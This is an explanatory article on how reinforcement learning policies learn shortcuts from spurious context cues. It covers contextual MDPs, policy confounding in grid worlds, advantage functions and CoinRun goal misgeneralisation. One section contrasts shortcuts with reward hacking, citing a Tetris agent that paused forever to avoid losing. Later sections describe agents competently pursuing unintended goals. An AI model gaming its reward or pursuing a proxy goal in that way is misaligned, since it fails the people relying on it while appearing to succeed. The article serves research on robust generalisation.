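# How reinforcement learning policies learn shortcuts from spurious context cues

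## What a contextual policy is, and what makes a cue spurious

In reinforcement learning, a shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a signal that merely accompanied the right action during training. An agent that has learned a shortcut does well as long as the signal still accompanies the right action. When it no longer does, the agent fails, often with its skills intact. For example, it may steer smoothly to the wrong place. The problem is worst for agents that must handle many variants of a task, because they have to work out which variant they face, and almost anything that differs between variants can serve as a hint.

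Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes a state, chooses an action, and receives the next state and a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. The return is the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Training changes the policy to raise the expected return, and the return does not depend on why an action was right. If the exit is always behind the red door, an agent that heads for the red door collects the same reward as one that finds the exit by reading the map.

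### Contexts, and policies that see them

Real tasks, unlike textbook environments, come in families whose members follow different rules. *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) uses "context" to mean the features that distinguish one member from another. Context stays fixed while the agent acts, or changes far more slowly than the state does. One of the paper's examples is the friction in a robot's joints, which determines how much torque a movement needs. A simpler example is the position of a goal in an empty grid, somewhere to the left or right of the agent. Moving the goal changes which steps earn reward, but not where each step takes the agent.

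A contextual Markov decision process (cMDP) extends an ordinary Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities T, a reward function R and a distribution ρ over starting states. In a cMDP, S and A stay fixed while T, R and ρ depend on a context c, so each value of c defines an ordinary Markov decision process with its own T_c, R_c and ρ_c. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, write J(π, c) for the expected discounted return of policy π in context c. They seek a policy whose J is within a small margin of the best achievable value in every test context. A policy's regret in a context is the difference between the best achievable J and its own.

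A context-oblivious policy, π(s), receives only the state, whereas a context-aware policy, π(s, c), also receives the context. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the difference with a toy case that has one state, two actions and two contexts. The actions and contexts are each numbered 0 and 1, and the reward is 1 if action and context differ and 0 if they match. If the two contexts are equally likely, a context-oblivious policy earns an average reward of at most 0.5, while a context-aware policy can always earn 1.

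Benjamins and colleagues proved that, for an arbitrary cMDP, an optimal policy is only guaranteed to exist if it takes the context as an input. Their proof relies on conflict states, which the agent can reach in two contexts that call for different actions there. A context-oblivious policy must pick one action in such a state and be wrong in one of the contexts. Where there are no conflict states, one can combine the optimal policies for each context into a single policy that needs no context. They also note that observations may reveal the context, which matters for shortcuts. If every level with its goal on the left also has a blue floor, a policy that nominally sees only the state can act as though it knew the context. Benjamins and colleagues do not consider this a reliable way to avoid conflicts.

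Benjamins and colleagues tested how much worse an agent performs when it cannot observe the context. They trained one agent on 64 versions of CartPole, a simulation in which a cart must keep a pole upright. Each version had a different pole length, and the agent received no information about the length. Compared with 64 specialists, each trained on one length, the general agent scored at least 30 points lower on average and completed around 40% fewer episodes. Adding the context values to the observation helped a simulated walker in fluids of varying viscosity learn faster and score higher, but it brought no meaningful gain in mean performance for an agent swinging up pendulums of varying length.

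Often the agent can't observe the context directly and has to infer it from what has happened so far, using a network called a context encoder. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey with some small experiments, includes a twelve-step gambling task in which a hidden variable decides which option is best and each step gives a hint that is wrong 35% of the time. A standard agent reached 86.7% success, while an agent with a network that estimated the hidden variable from the episode's observations, actions and rewards reached 99.4%. Inferring the context from history works well here, but it also increases the number of possible cues, because the estimate can use anything in the history that correlates with the context.

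Biedenkapp divides contexts by where they come from. The environment imposes allogenic context, such as gravity, payload or the layout of the walls. The agent cannot alter it, and it tends to stay constant and then jump, as when a robot steps off a paved path onto grass. Autogenic context arises from the agent's own behaviour or internal state. The standard example is a draining battery, whose charge changes gradually. Biedenkapp acknowledges that the distinction depends on the frame of reference, since other agents are part of the environment if they ignore the learner, but their behaviour is partly the learner's doing if they react to it. The distinction is still useful for thinking about cues. A cue in allogenic context usually comes from whoever built the training levels. In autogenic context, the policy can create the correlation behind a cue through the paths it takes, which is known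 as policy confounding. A jump in allogenic context also leaves the agent with an outdated estimate for a while.

### Task variables, cues and shortcuts

If the goal in the empty grid is out of sight, the agent must choose a direction before it can see where the goal is. The side the goal is on is the task variable, the part of the context that determines which action is right. Floor colour is also part of the context, since it stays fixed through the episode, but changing it would not move the goal. If blue floors were correlated with left-hand goals in training, floor colour is a spurious cue, and "on blue, go left" is a shortcut. A context-aware policy is therefore not specially protected from shortcuts, since giving it more of the context may just give it more spurious cues.

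Such correlations usually come from either sampling error or a third variable that affects both quantities. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) illustrates the second case with tides and the brightness of the night, which rise and fall together because both depend on the lunar phase. Holding back the tide would not darken the sky. In a training set for agents, the third variable is often a designer's habit or the data collector's routine.

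*Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) defines the ideal policy by a condition on probabilities. Let u stand for the features that determine the right action, such as the shape and pose of an object a robot must pick up, and v for features that do not, such as background texture. The ideal policy satisfies P(a | u, v) = P(a | u), meaning that for a given u, changing v does not change the probability of any action a. Somebody has to decide which features belong in u. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues concede that the intended solution depends on who is judging, although people usually have firm expectations about it.

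A policy can fail in a new setting for reasons other than a shortcut. Incompetence is the easiest of these to rule out, because an incompetent policy also does badly in training. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) studies robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction, and that learn chiefly from demonstrations rather than reward. The experimenters kept a familiar scene but gave an instruction for a different task. One policy, OpenVLA-OFT, carried out the new instruction in 0.4% of trials. In 78.6% of trials it completed the task that had gone with that scene in training, so its failure to follow the instruction was not due to a lack of skill at moving objects.

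Memorisation is a separate problem, in which a policy trained on few levels learns what to do in each of them without learning anything that applies to others. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual result, a training return far above the return in unseen contexts. The standard measure is the generalisation gap, which *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) defines as the mean value on the training levels minus the mean value on held-out levels from the same distribution. Testing on fresh levels reveals memorisation but not a shortcut, because the floor is still blue when the goal is on the left. But with only a dozen training levels, a cue may match the right action by chance, and a policy that follows it will fail on fresh levels just as one that memorised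 would.

Reward hacking is the failure most often confused with shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe an algorithm that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing, and they treat such loopholes as shortcuts in the reward function. For contextual policies, it is better to distinguish the two. The Tetris algorithm exploited a flawed reward function and would keep earning reward the same way in any new game. In the grid, the reward function is correct throughout, but the agent stops earning reward as soon as the floor colours change. Correcting the reward function would therefore fix the Tetris algorithm's behaviour but not the grid agent's. Goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training, is related to the grid failure.

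### A worked example

In a simple example, the goal is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The agent has two signals: a sensor reading of the goal's side, which is correct 90% of the time, and the floor colour, which matches the goal's side 95% of the time. Given the goal's true side, the two signals' errors are independent. The agent chooses a direction once and earns 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, so its expected return equals its success rate.

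When the two signals agree, the policy can follow both. The colour is right and the reading wrong with probability 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095, and the reading is right and the colour wrong with probability 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045, so the signals disagree on 14% of episodes. The colour is right in about 68% of those episodes, so the policy with the highest return follows the colour. It succeeds 95% of the time, and no way of combining the two signals does better. Following the reading alone would succeed 90% of the time.

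| Rule | In training | Colour random at test | Colour reversed at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the floor colour | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Follow the 90% reading | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Follow a perfect reading | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Relying on colour gains the policy five points in training, but the policy loses 40 points if the colours become random and 85 if they reverse. Training correctly found the policy that scores best on the training data, and a more powerful optimiser would find it faster.

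With more evidence about the task variable, the best policy relies less on the cue but doesn't ignore it. Suppose the agent gets three independent readings instead of one. A majority vote among them is right 97.2% of the time, which is more accurate than the colour alone. But the best policy still follows the colour when the readings split two to one, because two opposing readings cancel out and the remaining one gives odds of 9 to 1, while the colour gives odds of 19 to 1. That policy scores 98.55% in training, but drops to 86.4% with random colours and about 74% with reversed colours. The majority vote stays at 97.2% in all three cases.

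If the single reading is instead perfect, the colour adds nothing, and the best policy ignores it and scores 100%. A policy that follows the colour still scores 95%, because colour and goal disagree in only one episode in twenty. Only those episodes penalise following the colour, and if training stops early or explores poorly, the policy may never learn from them. Training therefore rewards the shortcut in the first version of the example but merely tolerates it in this one. Longer or better training can remove a tolerated shortcut but not a rewarded one, which requires a change to the training levels, the signals that the agent receives or the objective.

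A learner can rely on the cue even when the input also contains a perfect signal, because the cue may be easier to extract. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the answer, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it from the input. A network can use the more available feature even though it is less predictive. For example, a floor colour fills the screen, whereas the network may need several layers of processing to work out the position of a goal.

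A model can also learn a shortcut when it is trained for a long time. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, built a classification problem in which one input is the answer itself and another is a cue, scaled up tenfold, that agrees with the answer 90% of the time in training and 10% at test. The other 298 inputs are noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples until the loss was almost zero. It was right on every training example but on fewer than 40% of test examples. Their explanation is that gradient training on this loss tends towards the smallest weights that separate all the examples by a fixed margin. Because the cue is large, a small weight on it has a large effect on the output, and the model memorises the exceptions by fitting their noise. They also proved that a linear classifier with equal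 margins on all the training examples would rely on the true feature alone, given fewer inputs than examples. The theorem does not carry over directly to reinforcement learning, because it assumes a fixed set of labelled examples and an agent's policy helps to determine which examples it meets, but the experiment does show that a model can score perfectly in training without learning a sound rule.

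A simple control task shows both sorts of shortcut. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* reports a CartPole experiment that added eight features to the four physical readings. The extra features encoded the best action during training and turned into noise at test. An agent that saw only the physical readings scored 500, the maximum, in both training and test. An agent that saw all twelve features scored 416 in training and 15 at test. The cues were not necessary, since the physical readings suffice for a perfect score, and the cues did not raise the training score. With a pole three times as heavy, however, the agent with the cues scored 490 in training, against 346 for the agent without them, and then fell to 14 at test. The physical readings still describe the state completely in that version, so the cues were unnecessary in principle, but they seem to have made the task easier to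 learn within the training allowed. The experiment is small, with three to five training runs per condition, but the drops are so large that more runs are hardly needed.

### Testing the same task with and without the cue

In the first version of the example, the shortcut scores higher than the intended rule in training and on new episodes from the same distribution, no matter how many are tested. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Stars had always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network could fit the data equally well by using shape, location, or the number of white pixels, and all three rules would score the same on test pictures that kept the pattern. When the test controlled for location, the network's accuracy fell to chance.

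An average success rate can also hide failures. The policy that follows the colour when a perfect reading is available succeeds on every episode where the two agree, fails on every episode where they disagree, and averages 95% overall. One remedy is to score the disagreements separately. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) defines shortcut features using such conflicting samples. In reinforcement learning the counterpart is a distinguishing level, a task variant in which following the cue and doing the intended task require different behaviour.

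Counterfactual evaluation compares a policy's behaviour on the same task with and without the cue, holding everything else fixed. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines its measure as the rate at which an agent takes a given action with the cue present minus the rate with the cue absent. Because only the cue changes, it must be responsible for the difference. The method also detects shortcuts that checking final answers would miss. For example, a language-model agent may call a search tool because of a tag in the prompt, ignore the result and still answer correctly.

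When the colour in the grid is swapped rather than removed, the measure distinguishes the policies. The policy that follows the colour changes direction in every pair of runs, and the policy that follows the reading never does. The policy with three readings, which scored 98.55% in training, changes direction in 27% of pairs, the ones in which its readings disagree.

The idea is much older than machine learning. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) retells the story of Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to understand human language until investigators found that he could not answer without seeing a human face. Geirhos and colleagues tell a similar story of rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze but were smelling the paint.

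Removing a cue can give misleading results, however. An observation with a piece missing may be unlike anything in training, so a policy can fail because the input is unfamiliar, even if it didn't rely on the cue. Swapping the cue's value for another one seen in training avoids this. The change must also leave the correct action the same, which is easy to guarantee in a simulator and hard with natural images. Relying on a cue is not necessarily a mistake, since an agent with a poor sensor may have no better information. The method also tests only the cues that someone has thought of.

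For these reasons, what one can conclude from a study depends on its design. A proof can show that a shortcut is the best policy, or an unavoidable one, under stated assumptions, but not whether actual training meets them. Experimenters who plant the cue themselves know how strong the correlation was and can repeat the training without it, so they can show that the correlation caused the behaviour, but not how common such cues are in ordinary training sets. Tests on agents that other people trained for other purposes come closer to answering that question, but they usually show only that an agent depends on some feature, because there is seldom an otherwise identical agent trained without the correlation to compare it with. Trials of remedies help check the causal explanation, since a policy that depends on a cue should recover when the cue is removed. They are less informative when, as in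 the CartPole experiment, the experimenters had to know beforehand which features to remove.

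## Correlations that the policy creates itself: proofs and grid-world experiments

*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) introduced the term "policy confounding" for spurious correlations that the agent's own behaviour creates. As the agent improves, it explores less and repeats the same few paths. Along those paths, some features occur together even though they have no fixed connection elsewhere in the environment. In the platform game CoinRun, by contrast, the correlation came from the level design, because every training level had the coin at the right-hand end.

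One example is an office robot that fetches coffee from one room and copies from another. The quickest way to the coffee machine is a direct corridor, so the robot enters the printer room only when somebody wants copies. When something blocks the corridor, the robot goes for coffee through the printer room and returns with a photocopy. This is a failure of out-of-trajectory generalisation: the agent cannot cope with a path that was always possible in its training environment but that it did not usually take. A wet floor would test something different, because the robot has never driven on one.

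### The Frozen T-Maze

The main example in *Bad Habits* is a small maze with a green goal and a purple goal at its right-hand end. The agent starts on the left, where it sees a green or purple signal. It receives a reward of +1 for reaching the goal that matches the signal, −1 for reaching the other one, and −0.1 for each step. The agent can always see its own location, but it sees the signal only in the starting cell and has to remember it after that. The goal's colour is the task variable.

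Early in training, the agent wanders. It arrives near the goals sometimes after a green signal and sometimes after a purple one, so it can't tell from its location which goal is right. At this stage, it has to remember the signal to do better than guessing.

Then the agent discovers the shortest routes. Several are equally short, but suppose it settles on an upper path after green and a lower path after purple. The signal now determines the first move, which determines every later location, so an agent on the upper path must have seen green. After the first move, a policy that uses only the agent's location will pick the right goal every time and earn as much reward as one that remembers the signal. This works only if the two paths share no cells after the start, because an agent's location in a shared cell would not show which signal it had seen.

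The test maze has a patch of ice in the middle that slides the agent from the upper path to the lower one, or the reverse. An agent that saw green and took the upper path therefore ends up on the lower one. It can still head for the green goal if it remembers the signal, but if it relies on location, it continues to the purple goal and loses a point. The ice only moves the agent to places it could have walked to in the original maze.

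This shortcut is harder to train away than following the floor colour despite having a perfect reading, because the colour was sometimes wrong. In the T-Maze, the settled policy never produces an episode in which location and signal disagree, so further training on its own experience does not push it back towards using the signal.

### The formal account

Suau and colleagues describe a state as a list of variables. In the T-Maze, these are all the locations, actions and signal readings so far. A representation Φ keeps some of the variables and discards the rest. It is Markov if the variables it keeps are enough to predict the reward and the next value of the representation, for every state s and action a:

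R(s, a) = R(Φ(s), a) and Pr(Φ(s′) | s, a) = Pr(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a)

A Markov representation is minimal if no smaller selection of its variables would still be Markov. In the T-Maze, the minimal representation consists of the initial signal X₀ and the current location Lₜ.

A π-Markov representation must satisfy these equations only in the states that a particular policy π visits, and only for the actions that π takes there. Suau and colleagues prove that such a representation never needs more variables than a minimal Markov one and sometimes needs fewer. In the extreme case, an agent that never leaves its starting cell always gets the same reward, so it needs no variables. When a policy stops taking an action, it may also stop visiting some states, and a variable that mattered only in those states becomes redundant. Under the optimal policy in the T-Maze, location alone is π-Markov from the first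 move onwards.

The definition of policy confounding uses the do-operator, a notation from causal inference for setting a variable by intervention instead of merely observing it. Conditioning on Φ(s) takes in only the states with that value that the policy actually visits. Writing do(Φ(s)) takes in every state with that value, whether or not the policy ever goes there. A policy π confounds a representation Φ if, for some s, s′ and a, either of these holds:

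R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

Pr^π(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a) ≠ Pr^π(Φ(s′) | do(Φ(s)), a)

Four combinations of signal and final location are possible in the T-Maze, and the settled policy produces only two of them.

| Signal at the start | Goal reached | Reward on arrival | Occurs under the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Green | +1 | Yes |
| Purple | Green | −1 | No |
| Purple | Purple | +1 | Yes |
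| Green | Purple | −1 | No |

Suppose the agent reaches the green goal at step 8. Under the optimal policy π*, R^π*(L₈ = green goal) = +1, because the agent goes there only after a green signal. If an intervention places the agent at the green goal instead, R^π*(do(L₈ = green goal)) can be +1 or −1, because the intervention does not change which signal the agent saw. The two quantities differ, so the policy confounds the representation that keeps only location.

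The paper's main theorem generalises this. If a π-Markov representation uses only some of the variables in a minimal representation, then π confounds it. The proof is by contradiction. Without confounding, the equations for reward and transitions would hold in all states with the same representation value, including those π never visits, so the representation would be Markov. But by the definition of minimal, no representation that uses only some of those variables is Markov.

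A confounded representation can also include a variable that is irrelevant to the task. In another example from the paper, the agent sees its location and a clock. It always starts in the same cell and takes the same route, so it can choose each step from the time alone. Suau and colleagues based the example on earlier experiments in which game agents attended to timers and background clouds.

A representation that keeps the signal is also π-Markov under the optimal policy and earns the same return, so the theorem does not show that a network will drop the signal. A neural network can forget the signal because it uses the same weights for many states, and training on the current paths can overwrite what it learned on earlier ones. An agent that stores a separate value for every state in a table cannot forget it this way. Experiments are needed to test whether networks forget the signal in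 practice.

### Experiments in three grid worlds

Suau and colleagues trained agents in the T-Maze and two other small worlds, with ten random seeds per condition. In Key2Door, the agent must collect a key at the beginning of a corridor, then open a door at the far end. It cannot see whether it has the key, so it has to remember where it has been. In training, it always starts at the left end, so it has the key by the time it nears the door. In the test, it starts in the second-to-last cell without the key.

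Policy confounding can occur even when the agent sees everything it needs at every step, as in the Diversion grid world, which requires no memory. The observation gives the agent's column and row, but the best path runs along the top row, so the agent can ignore the row. In the test, a diversion sign forces it into the bottom row.

The experiments compared two standard algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and a deep Q-network (DQN). PPO is on-policy, meaning it learns from episodes the current policy has just produced. DQN is off-policy and learns from a replay buffer, which stores past experience, including that of earlier policies. In all three worlds, PPO's return in the test version rose at first and then fell as the agent committed to a path, while its training return stayed high. DQN still performed optimally in both the training and test versions long after it had converged.

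The rise and fall suggests that the PPO agents learned something close to the right rule and then lost it. To check this, Suau and colleagues used counterfactual evaluation on the signal, the variable the agent should use. They gave the T-Maze policy the same history of observations twice, once with the true signal and once with the other colour, and measured how much its action probabilities changed. Before training, switching the signal made almost no difference. After 10,000 steps it made a large difference in the top right cell, close to the goals. By 30,000 steps the effect there was weaker. By 100,000 it had disappeared, while the effect in the starting cell had grown, so the agent was using the signal only for its first move.

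These measurements make it unlikely that the PPO agents failed merely because ice was unfamiliar. DQN's success on the same ice is further evidence against that explanation. Comparing PPO with DQN is less informative about the cause, because the algorithms differ in much more than the age of their data. A cleaner experiment changed only the size of DQN's replay buffer. DQN continued to perform well in the icy maze when the buffer held 100,000 experiences, but when it held 10,000, test return declined after the initial exploration phase. A full buffer discards its oldest experiences first, so a small one soon holds only the paths of recent, similar policies. Buffer size also affected test performance in the other two worlds.

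### Exploration and noise

If narrow experience causes the problem, making the agent stray from its usual path should help. In the original runs, DQN's rate of random actions fell to zero after 20,000 steps. When the experimenters kept it at 10%, DQN coped with the icy maze even with the small buffer. For PPO, they replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one 20% of the time, and its test return in the T-Maze no longer fell. Random actions also helped in Diversion but were not enough in Key2Door.

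*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) analyses a slightly different version of Key2Door, and the figures suggest why noise falls short there. The agent starts in cell 2 of a corridor of seven cells, numbered 0 to 6, and can see whether it has the key. If a random choice between left and right replaces one action in five, an otherwise perfect agent still makes the best move 90% of the time. It then has the key on 99.9% of its visits to cell 6, so the noise produces almost no experience of being there without the key. An agent that moves entirely at random has the key on 83.2% of its visits. In the T-Maze, by contrast, a couple of random moves can take the agent from one path to the other.

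Adding more noise is not always an option, because random actions can be dangerous for a physical robot, and enough of them can change which policy is best. For example, a path along the edge of a cliff is good only if random actions never send the agent over the edge.

*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) begins with a cross-shaped grid in which the agent must move from the end of an arm to the centre. There are four training contexts, each with its own starting arm and background colour. An agent that always goes straight to the centre sees each colour with only one correct action. If it also moves between the arms, it sees every colour with every correct action, and the correlation disappears. In an experiment with 100 seeds, PPO learned all four contexts perfectly but failed with a new background colour. The correlation depends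 on both the designer's pairing of colours with starting arms and the policy's direct route to the centre.

But visiting more states does not ensure that the agent learns accurate values for them. DQN estimates the value of an action partly from its own estimates for the states that follow. When exploration leads to states that the agent rarely visits, those estimates are often wrong, and fitting wrong values can introduce new spurious correlations. In Four Rooms, a grid of connected rooms with varying doorways and goals, Weltevrede and colleagues found that a DQN agent that explored more throughout training covered more of the environment but did not end up with more accurate values.

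Their alternative, Explore-Go, begins each training episode by exploring for a random length of time, ignoring reward. The agent then starts the task from wherever it ends up, and the main policy learns only from what follows. This gives it practice at solving the task from unusual states and so improves its value estimates for them. In Four Rooms, with 200 training contexts and 20 seeds, Explore-Go improved performance on unseen contexts for both DQN and PPO, and DQN with Explore-Go did better than DQN with more exploration throughout. It also helped in a first-person maze built with the ViZDoom game engine. Weltevrede and colleagues did not test Suau's corridor, but a random opening phase there would sometimes leave the agent near the door without the key, which 20% noise almost never does.

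### The advantage function

Suau argues that the advantage function, a standard part of on-policy training, already counteracts policy confounding. Policy-gradient algorithms, including PPO, adjust the probability of each action the agent has tried in proportion to a weight. The weight can be the action value Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s. More often it is the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the average value of the state under the current policy. Subtracting V makes the updates less noisy without changing their average.

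Now suppose that the agent's representation has dropped a variable. V then depends only on Φ(s), so it averages over all the state-action pairs that look the same under Φ. Let p be the proportion of these that are the pair (s, a) itself, and let Q̃ be the average value of the others. Then V = pQ + (1 − p)Q̃, and so

A = Q − V = (1 − p)(Q − Q̃)

The factor (1 − p) is smaller for pairs that occur more often. It is close to 1 for a rare pair, so nearly all of the difference between that pair's value and the average of the rest remains.

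Suau works this out for cell 6 of the corridor, next to the door, under increasingly skilled policies. The representation here keeps only location. Moving right earns a reward of 1 with the key and 0 without it.

| Probability of the best action | Agent has the key in cell 6 | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
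| 0.7 | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

With raw action values, the weights in the last two columns would stay at 1 and 0 throughout. The agent would keep reinforcing the move to the right whenever it arrived with the key. When it arrived without the key and moved right anyway, it would learn nothing from the mistake because the weight would be 0. With advantages, the routine success soon has almost no effect on the policy, while the rare mistake has a large effect.

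Between the first and last rows, the advantage of moving right with the key shrinks about fiftyfold, while the factor (1 − p) shrinks only about sixfold, from 0.58 to 0.10. The rest of the decline comes from the narrowing gap between Q and Q̃. As the policy improves, the agent is nearly always in cell 6 with the key, and even a step to the left then lowers its expected return only slightly.

The argument also depends on training with limited samples. Subtracting V does not change the exact gradient, so an agent with unlimited data would learn the same policy either way. In practice, every example of cell 6 in a batch may come from an agent that has the key, and an update based on raw values can be far too large. Larger batches should therefore help agents trained on raw values. In Suau's experiments, they did in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the T-Maze.

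Suau trained agents on action values and on advantages in all three worlds, using PPO and a simpler policy-gradient algorithm, REINFORCE, with ten seeds each. Agents trained on advantages did well in the test versions, while those trained on action values did badly. In the T-Maze, the PPO agent trained on advantages kept using the signal throughout the maze. It also kept taking various equally short paths, whereas the agent trained on action values settled on one path per signal. Varied paths would weaken the correlation between location and signal, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of the reweighting from that of the variety.

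This seems to conflict with the earlier results, since PPO normally uses advantages and still failed in all three worlds. Suau attributes the failures to normalisation, which most PPO implementations use to rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard spread before the update. If most of the advantages in a batch are tiny, normalisation enlarges them again. In Key2Door, PPO did poorly in the test with normalisation and well without it, which supports the explanation. If the explanation is right, many PPO agents lose this benefit of using advantages when they normalise them.

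*Learning Endogenous Representation in Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Estimation* gives another reason to expect advantages to help. It shows that one can write the advantage function using only variables that the agent's actions affect, which is not generally possible for action values. In a toy experiment, estimating advantages directly helped the agent learn to ignore variables outside its control. Ignoring those variables would not solve the problem in the T-Maze, however, because the misleading variable there is the agent's own location, which its actions affect.

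Suau claims that advantages can mitigate policy confounding, but does not claim that they guarantee a sound representation. The analysis assumes that states and actions are discrete and that the estimates of Q come at least partly from complete episodes. If a network with the same gaps in its representation also estimated Q, the formula would not hold as it stands. Suau draws no conclusions about complex environments because all three worlds were designed to bring out the effect.

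### Larger agents

The grid worlds are close to ideal for policy confounding because each has a fixed start, predictable moves and a variable that becomes redundant once the agent finds a good path. Large agents often train from many starting points, which should weaken the correlations their policies create, but they also have many more variables that might happen to be correlated. Suau and colleagues say they did not investigate how common the problem is in realistic settings.

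There is good evidence that larger agents can fail when they leave their usual paths. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, trained 160 agents to control simulated robots in four environments, then had agents take over partway through other agents' successful runs. In Humanoid, where the agent controls a two-legged figure, PPO agents failed 3.9% of the time in ordinary tests but 81.6% when they took over from other PPO agents. For soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm, the failure rate rose from 0.92% to 38.0%. Takeovers were much easier in the four-legged Ant, where agents failed between about 2% and 10% of the time.

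Suau and colleagues regard these failures as a simple form of policy confounding. Each humanoid agent kept its balance with a characteristic posture, and its policy could learn to rely on features of that posture that would mean nothing under another policy. But different agents visited states that hardly overlapped, so the agent taking over may have failed simply because it had never learned to handle the position it was in. A failed handover therefore does not identify a variable that the policy has stopped using. In the T-Maze, by contrast, the agent has encountered every location and both signals on its usual paths, and only the combination is unusual.

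Lan and colleagues also trained SAC agents that sometimes started from states in their own earlier runs. This cut failures after a handover by more than a factor of three in most settings, without harming ordinary performance. Like a large replay buffer, the method keeps older behaviour in the training data, which would help against policy confounding but would also help an agent that had seen too few postures.

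Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already proposed testing agents by starting them partway through other agents' runs. They distinguished states an agent could reach but usually doesn't from states it could never reach. In one test, they used a DQN agent trained on Amidar, a game in which the player earns points by tracing the lines of a grid. Filling in a single line segment at the start cut the agent's reward by an order of magnitude. However, the agent could never have reached that position in training, so the result is not strictly a failure of out-of-trajectory generalisation.

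Suau also cites *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) as evidence of policy confounding. MuZero plans its moves with a learned model that predicts rewards and values. In tests on Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout, the model's predictions became less accurate the more a policy differed from the one that had collected the data. This shows that the model depends on how the agent usually behaves, but not that it has replaced a necessary variable with a spurious one. MuZero's search favours actions that its current policy already makes likely, and the model is most accurate for those actions. The errors may therefore do little harm until something forces the agent to behave differently.

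## Cues planted in training levels: proofs and maze experiments

Policy confounding depends on the paths an agent takes, but a designer can also build a spurious correlation into the training levels, where it holds on every path. The best-known case is CoinRun, a game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents perform on unseen levels. The agent starts at the far left, dies if it hits an obstacle, and earns reward only by reaching the coin. A program can generate as many different levels as the experimenters want, so memorising a few doesn't help the agent, but the coin is at the far right in all of them.

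In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on CoinRun levels that had a wall next to the coin, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The benchmark already paired the coin with the wall, and the experimenters added the test levels that broke this pairing.

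An agent that always runs right will hit some coins by accident, so its success rate can look fairly good. *CoinRun* (2023), a replication, trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The trained agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of test levels, while a baseline agent, used to estimate how often an agent gets the coin by accident, got it in 55.5%. The trained agent may have done better only because it was skilled at avoiding monsters and lava. It ran past coins that it did not happen to touch.

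"Move right" and "go to the wall" both describe what the agents did. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and passed through it every time. PPO also trains a critic, a network that estimates the value of each state. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different cues, neither of which was the coin.

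Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on mixtures of ordinary levels and levels with randomly placed coins. With random coins in 2% of training levels, agents were much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and higher percentages helped further. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, describe 2% as enough to prevent the failure, a little stronger than the original claim that it greatly improved behaviour. Since an agent running right picks up many of the random coins, it was penalised for ignoring the coin in fewer than 2% of training levels.

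### Defining goal misgeneralisation

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define goal misgeneralisation as a case where a model is capable of achieving the intended goal in the test setting but behaves there in a way that is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with another. They provisionally count a model as capable of a task if it would need little tuning, compared with training from scratch, to perform the task well. Behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing the corresponding task well. The definition does not require the network to represent a goal internally.

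In one of their examples, an agent must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode. In training, it often had a partner bot that visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow the bot. When the experimenters replaced the partner with a bot that used a wrong order, the agent followed that bot too and did far worse than a random policy. It could observe its own past rewards, so it had the information it needed to discover the mistake. When the experimenters instead turned its view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map, a capability failure that did much less damage.

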